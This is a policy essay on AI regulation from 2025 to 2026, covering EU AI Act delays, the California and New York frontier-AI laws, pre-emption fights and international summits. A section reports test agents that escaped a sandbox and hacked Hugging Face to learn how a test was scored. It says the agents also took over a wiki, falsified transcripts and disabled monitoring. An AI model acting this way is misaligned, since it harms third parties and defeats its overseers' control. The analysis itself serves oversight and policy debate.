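If the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them. The Commission could issue guidance or write its own "common specifications", which, like the standards, give a presumption of compliance. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It would be sensible for the Commission to prepare the specifications now as a backup, even if that offended CEN and CENELEC.

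Many governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that will enforce the rules, and the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification* recounts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) found the guidelines still in draft on 20 November. Under the draft, having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't by itself take hiring software out of the high-risk category.

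### Who gains from the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause. Their best argument concerned legal certainty, since a provider that built its bias tests around one measure in 2026 might have to rebuild them in 2027 if the standard required a different one. The regulation partly supports this argument. It attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in producing standards and establishing national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by ERTICO, a partnership that includes transport companies, welcomes the result as more proportionate and friendlier to innovation.

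But the postponement also caused uncertainty. Until six days before the deadline, companies had to prepare for rules that might not apply, and those that prepared properly spent money that less careful competitors saved.

Civil-society groups thought the EU was giving in to lobbying. In November 2025 more than 120 of them, including trade unions, condemned the wider package of digital reforms as a historic rollback of fundamental rights. Job applicants must wait 16 more months for the new safeguards. Anti-discrimination and data-protection laws still apply, but an applicant who suspects bias has to find evidence, which the Act's logs and documentation would have made easier.

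The delay will also have effects after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could use a tool launched in November 2027 for years without its provider having to comply. Frequent software changes should limit the exemption, but a provider would have a reason to put off improvements that might count as significant.

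### Who writes the standards

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

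Both could be roughly right if some of the independents are consultants, whom the campaigners counted with industry. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login and the committee's list of members omits their employers. Voting rights are also unequal. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 partner organisations, including trade union and consumer groups, could comment in the enquiry on the first standard, but only countries could vote.

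The Commission defends industry's role by saying that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to a ban, but publishing the name of each expert's employer would not exclude anyone. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

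Industry influence explains only part of the delay. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. The trade unions and consumer groups on the committee have also pressed for detailed requirements that take time to negotiate. The schedule was unrealistic for any committee that had to reach consensus on questions that researchers still dispute.

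### The turn to competitiveness

The delay also fits a broader change in EU policy. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology. He called for up to €800 billion of extra investment a year and criticised the burden of EU digital rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. Most of the €200 billion was to come from private investors, so the figure is more an investment target than planned EU spending.

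That month the Commission also said it would withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The EU was therefore adopting some aims of state-directed acceleration while still preparing to enforce a precautionary law. The two can coexist, since public money for computing centres does not require weaker rules for hiring software. But officials who want European companies to grow quickly will be more receptive to their complaints about deadlines.

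The amending regulation loosened some rules but also gave the AI Office new inspection powers and banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending its system to produce such material, if that output is foreseeable and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That wording is about as vague as "sufficiently representative", and no harmonised standard explains it, but the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the regulation entered into force. Legislators were evidently willing to let companies work out the details when the harm was obvious and few respectable businesses would defend the product.

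## California and New York: company safety plans made law

California and New York require by law that each large frontier developer write and follow its own safety plan. Legislators choose which subjects the plan must cover but let the company decide what to promise. This avoided the delay in the EU, which wrote duties for high-risk AI and then had to wait for committees to explain how companies could meet them.

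### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) with the amended New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

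| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Has trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
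| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who manage safety risks | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Illinois has since enacted a law on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

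Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision.

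A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and the security of its model weights. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Both state laws explicitly mention such models, while lawyers still dispute how far the EU's AI Act covers them.

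The laws have some odd gaps. By Anthropic's figures, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some of the most capable models. The penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with a frontier model and little revenue has duties but faces no stated fine for ignoring most of them. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so neither law would require a developer to report that a foreign government had stolen its model if nobody had yet been hurt.

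SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who warn the authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Winshell (2025) objects in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a legal violation, but an engineer outside the safety team who reported a danger that broke no law would probably have much weaker protection.

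The EU can fine a developer with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion, while California can collect at most $1 million for each violation.

### Enforced self-regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a similar arrangement in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), under the name "enforced self-regulation". It works in four steps:

1. The state requires each company to write rules for its own risks.
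2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back because they are too weak.
3. The company's own compliance staff monitor whether it follows them.
4. The state punishes the company if it breaks them.

The theory's main attraction is that a company knows its own risks better than any official. It can write rules that fit its products and revise them faster than a legislature could. This suits frontier AI well, where companies hold most of the facts and models change every few months. The industry also has only about ten leading developers, which weakens the standard objection that no regulator has the staff to review a separate rulebook for every firm.

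California and New York adopted the first and last steps but not the second. Neither law requires an official to approve a company's framework or sets a minimum level of safety that the framework must meet.

### Can a company rewrite its duties?

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before its release, and the tests would delay the next model by two months. Releasing the model without these tests would break the law. But the company could first change "will test" to "will test where practicable", and then release the model. SB 53 would require it to publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days. The justification must not be false or misleading, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone.

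So a company can lower its duties, but it must still cover all ten subjects and keep any promise that remains in force. This improves on the voluntary pledges, where nobody was responsible for deciding whether a company had broken its word. But SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its implied pause in February 2026, because the law would have required only that Anthropic publish and explain its new policy, which it did.

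As with the pledges, the risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to make their promises vague. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal frameworks separate from their voluntary policies.

New York could close part of the gap, because its new office can write regulations and require companies to publish more. The office might, for example, demand notice before a company weakens its framework. It probably could not reject a weak framework, since the act never mentions approval.

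### The stricter bills that failed

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut the model down fully. A company could not have escaped the ban on release by editing its own policy, because a court would have decided which risks were unreasonable. The disadvantage was that nobody could have known in advance how a court would rule.

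Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That is a fair objection to compute thresholds, but it also applies to SB 53, which he signed and which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) recounts that he set up a working group in the bill's place, and SB 53 drew on the group's report.

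New York's law lost its strictest rule in much the same way. The 2025 bill would have banned developers from releasing any model they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended act has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

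### Compliance so far

The most detailed public allegation concerns OpenAI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking its own framework. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the framework calls for OpenAI to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for three releases between June and September: a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

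OpenAI says that it complies with the law. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach to severe risks, and says that the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, however, the older document has no separate assessment for loss of control, which would weaken OpenAI's reply because the two documents would not cover the same risks. If that is right, OpenAI has a good internal policy but did not fully follow its legal framework, and SB 53 penalises that failure. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million.

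When California did sue OpenAI in November, over the Hugging Face break-in, it relied on unfair-competition and public nuisance law.

Outsiders can check little beyond the published documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from public-records requests. The exemption is sensible for details a hacker could use, but it also hides whether companies are reporting at all. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. New York's first summary is due a year later.

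California began adding to the law on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who audit AI companies. Neither law requires an audit, so companies can still assess themselves, although CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one of the laws' sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must register with the state by 2029 and may not review their own earlier work. They can also apply for a higher, government-approved status. A company that hires an approved auditor can cite this in its defence if someone sues it over harm from a model, though the audit will not settle the case.

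Nine days later Newsom ordered faster implementation and asked for advice on bolder steps. These included placing auditors inside frontier companies to verify their safety frameworks, and extending incident reports to cases where a company loses control of a model. Independent verification would come close to the regulator's review that SB 53 lacks. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

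### The contest over pre-emption

Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. Congress can do this by passing a statute, and Republicans have tried several times to pre-empt state AI laws this way.

The first attempt was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in Trump's 2025 budget bill. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times article, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. He warned that a ban without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

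Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, pointed out in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* (2025) that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

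Federal pressure may still have had some effect. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power.

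Meanwhile the White House asked Congress for a statute. In its March 2026 framework, it argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the framework, states would have kept their general laws on fraud and child protection.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The fines alone would have made the draft much tougher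 than SB 53.

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Anthropic's draft bill

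Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 because it did not want to wait for Washington, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden much of SB 53.

The draft covered the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have published safety frameworks, reported incidents to the Commerce Department and been assessed by independent evaluators, whom they could pay. The government could have blocked only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the department would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block a model, and no other federal agency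 could have halted it.

Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin pointed out that the department would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. States would lose the power to suspend a dangerous model. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, noted that Anthropic's own policy proposals from June had opposed pre-emption unless the federal regime was at least as strong as what Anthropic had proposed, and he thought the bill failed that test.

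The lawyer Charlie Bullock was kinder, calling it a fairly reasonable safety bill and preferring its rules on auditors' access to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he criticised it for not requiring the government to license auditors, because unlicensed auditors could compete for business by being lenient. He also saw a possible reason for the weak emergency power, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a strong one. The Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic that year, so the company had grounds to worry about such abuse.

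Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, promised to revise the section on pre-emption. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he defends the danger threshold as a direct copy of California's. SB 53 uses the same numbers to define which risks a company must plan for well in advance, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to determine when the government could step in. Officials would have had to show that the disaster was imminent, and by then it might have been too late to prevent it.

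Amodei's principles of November, which would let states go further than federal law, abandoned the draft's approach to pre-emption.

### One rule or fifty

Supporters of pre-emption say that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, argued at a debate in December that inconsistent laws are especially costly for small businesses. He pointed to laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it.

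That is a real conflict, but the frontier laws do not conflict in that way. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York rewrote its act to match California's. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The objection will be stronger if New York's office writes many rules of its own or other states choose different definitions. California seems to accept the principle on a smaller scale, since SB 53 overrides any city or county rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025.

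A better argument for federal law is that the dangers are national. An engineered pandemic would spread beyond California, and a state emergency office has no intelligence agency to help it judge a model. Newsom himself has called for strong national regulation.

Opponents of pre-emption reply that the state laws are the only binding American rules written for catastrophic risks from frontier models. If Congress removed them without an equally strong replacement, developers would return to voluntary pledges. Opponents also consider a temporary freeze risky because the field moves so fast. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who has proposed a similar law there, said at the same debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

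By early December 2026 no federal statute had overridden the state laws, and the November elections had improved their prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to pre-empt only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This "floor" would protect SB 53 wherever it was stricter, though someone would have to decide what counts as stricter if, for example, a state demanded faster incident reports than the federal law but less detail in them.

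Her bill would still need Republican votes. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance, and they will be far short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto by Trump. Republicans who want full pre-emption will no longer control either chamber. If neither side can pass its version, the state laws will stay in force.

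## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the responses to it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, without being told to. By mid-November, OpenAI, the EU, the White House, the FTC and California had all responded. Because they faced the same event, their responses can be compared by how soon each acted, what it found out and what it could force OpenAI to do.

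### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. When the agents found a way to communicate, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

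According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found in its technical report that these agents took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

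METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that a second check would disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack partly as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR's explanation seems better because the agents had little need to steal flags they could already produce. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the attack was unnecessary.

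METR inferred this motive from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had too much of it to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A few of the agents under investigation read the message board, decided that the hacking was wrong and left.

### What OpenAI disclosed and changed

The day counts below start on 11 July, when the agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on day 5, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the attack to its own agents on day 9 and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) made the link public on day 10. Hugging Face later published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune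 (2026).

Ten days is fairly quick, but OpenAI had warnings long before the break-in. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that it could continue. In early July the agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of these signs.

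Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August (day 46), when OpenAI published its own. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running AI models. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

But OpenAI also limited the investigation. It let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May, and it could redact anything that was not already public. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and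 redaction. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. METR has since called for independent investigations that also cover root causes and whether a developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks these could take weeks or months.

OpenAI made substantial changes without being ordered to. By day 14 it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Staff must pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert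 is false.

OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because the company had used the incident to improve its monitors. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

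Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

### Did anyone have to report it?

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the state's SB 53, told legislators on 10 August that the incident did not meet the law's threshold and that the companies had disclosed such incidents voluntarily. When the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether his office had received any reports at all, he did not answer directly, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. She thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would produce.

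KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is slightly less clear than this, because SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer, except in evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking instead. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But SB 53 covers such deception only if it also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so Snow's interpretation is reasonable.

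A broader reporting duty might have mattered more in May than in July. OpenAI's team noticed agents reaching the internet around 26 May. If SB 53 had required companies to report within 15 days of losing control of a model in testing, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. The state might not have acted on it, but someone outside OpenAI would have known about the loss of control.

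Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter one, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have helped, although they could easily have missed a problem that began in May.

The EU had required providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents since August 2025, but it isn't clear that this duty applied either. A serious incident must involve harm such as a death, major disruption to critical infrastructure or serious harm to property (DLA Piper, 2025). Stolen code might count as serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't settle this. The duty also applies only to models on the market, and OpenAI never released the one that drove the attack, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out.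 OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part that included copying private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so the legal case for a duty to report is strongest for the less serious part of the attack.

The public record also does not show whether OpenAI filed an EU report on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did file one on another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. It may have filed one on the break-in too, since Henna Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires.

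### What governments did

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, day 22. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe's response until then had been "silence". The Commission had sent its first formal information requests by 26 August, day 46, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them. Most concerned copyright and paperwork, and specific questions about the escapes came only in October.

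The White House Accord, which included a clause on hacking by models, came on day 80. OpenAI, the company at the centre of the case, had already promised stronger safeguards against such hacking in August, so the clause added little for it. Members of Congress had also demanded records from OpenAI, with little result.

The FTC's investigation into several leading AI companies became public the next day. The agency can compel companies to hand over documents, but its investigations are normally confidential. Even if it learns what OpenAI's managers knew in May, the public may not find out unless the agency brings a case.

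State attorneys general had been asking questions since August, when 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. In its announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General described the model as one OpenAI had released, which contradicts the company's account.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, day 128. He alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. He had already subpoenaed OpenAI, in September according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) or in October according to International Business Times UK.

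According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which METR's narrow investigation could not have established. The figure is OpenAI's own and is not a count of cyberattacks. Bonta's office also says the company has left detailed questions unanswered, so even a subpoena has not produced a full account.

Much of the case will depend on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings in May and June support him. OpenAI can reply that the agents used flaws nobody knew about, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. The second point may not help much, since a court could hold the failure to pass on a warning against OpenAI.

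The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, they would owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta has also asked for an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter more. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

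### The responses compared

| Response | Days after 11 July | Duty before the event? | Did outsiders get the facts? | Did anything have to change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement | 10 | None that clearly applied | Only what OpenAI published | No, but OpenAI made changes |
| METR's investigation | 46 | None | Yes, within OpenAI's limits | No |
| EU information requests | 46 at most | Yes, though its reach is disputed | The Commission can demand them | Companies had to answer |
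| White House Accord | 80 | None | Not at signing | No |
| FTC investigation made public | 81 | Yes, under general consumer law | The FTC can demand them | Not from an investigation alone |
| California's suit | 128 | Yes, under general state law | Some, and the state wants more | Only if a court orders it |

OpenAI had most of the facts first and decided which ones to share. The EU and California had legal powers over the company but used them later, while the federal government's most visible response was a voluntary text. OpenAI made all the known changes to its testing by choice and could reverse them.

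A more favourable interpretation is that the responses complemented one another. Lawsuits are slow partly because defendants get a chance to answer, so expecting one within ten days would be unfair. OpenAI's early disclosures also gave governments information they could use, and Bonta's complaint cites the company's reports on its monitoring. The prospect of legal trouble may in turn have encouraged OpenAI to be open. Its agents' behaviour helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53.

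AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* is more critical of this cooperation, arguing that the companies responsible largely wrote the regulatory response and that the proposed remedies ignore the engineering failures behind the break-in. The second criticism is overstated, because according to Engadget, OpenAI asked California to strengthen security requirements specifically to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls, which is what happened in July.

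The bigger weakness in the favourable interpretation is that California can sue a company over an incident the company had no duty to report. The next developer to lose control of its agents will know that OpenAI published a detailed account and was sued, so its lawyers may well recommend silence. A clear duty to report, with penalties for hiding an incident, would make silence riskier than disclosure.

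It is hard to know how often companies already keep quiet about incidents. OpenAI could hardly have done so in July, because Hugging Face had announced the attack and found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The German wiki case is more worrying. The agents took over the wiki in May, and neither OpenAI nor the AI Office noticed. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and the public learned of OpenAI's connection only in September.

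## Attempts at agreement between governments, 2023–2026

AI agents that escape from a test can cross a border in seconds, as OpenAI's did when they took over a wiki in Germany. Governments have been trying since 2023 to agree on how to handle such dangers. They have produced joint statements, two UN bodies and one treaty on AI, but none of these limits how capable a model may be.

| | Who joined | Who stayed out or objected | Main promise |
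|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No major AI power | Recognise severe risks and keep meeting |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | The US, UK, EU and others signed | China | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
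| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and UK | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | The General Assembly, without a vote | The US later voted against the panel's members | Scientific reports and yearly meetings |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China | No major AI power | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI |

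### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park. He persuaded the United States and China to sign the same text, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He did not seek binding rules. According to the Star Tribune, the governments agreed to work towards "shared agreement and responsibility" and to meet again in South Korea and France.

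Britain reserved the second day for a small group of countries "with shared values", and China did not attend. Those governments and several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reached a more practical agreement to work together on testing models before release. Sunak also announced that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an expert report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain and the United States announced their own AI safety institutes within days of each other.

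Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Ministers promised to help define thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks without proper safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Paris summit produced no thresholds, so the only limits were still those that companies set for themselves under their Seoul pledges.

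At the Paris summit, the hosts moved the focus away from catastrophic risk. President Emmanuel Macron used the event to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the closing statement contained little about such risk. The United States and Britain gave different reasons for objecting to the statement. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation and told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics suspected Britain of following Washington, which it denied.

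India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted the New Delhi summit a year later and focused on giving poorer countries access to computing power and skills. The United States signed the declaration this time, but Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The government could do both because the declaration was voluntary and required nothing it was not already willing to do.

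### A treaty with large exemptions

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-country human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later. China did not take part in the negotiations.

Countries that ratify the treaty must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people whose rights AI has violated a way to complain. For private companies, each country may either apply the treaty's duties directly or address the risks in some other way. Negotiators allowed this choice because the United States wanted to exclude private companies from the treaty.

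The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A government could argue that the Hugging Face break-in met this condition because the agents copied private data. But the treaty has no court to settle the question, only regular meetings of the countries that have joined.

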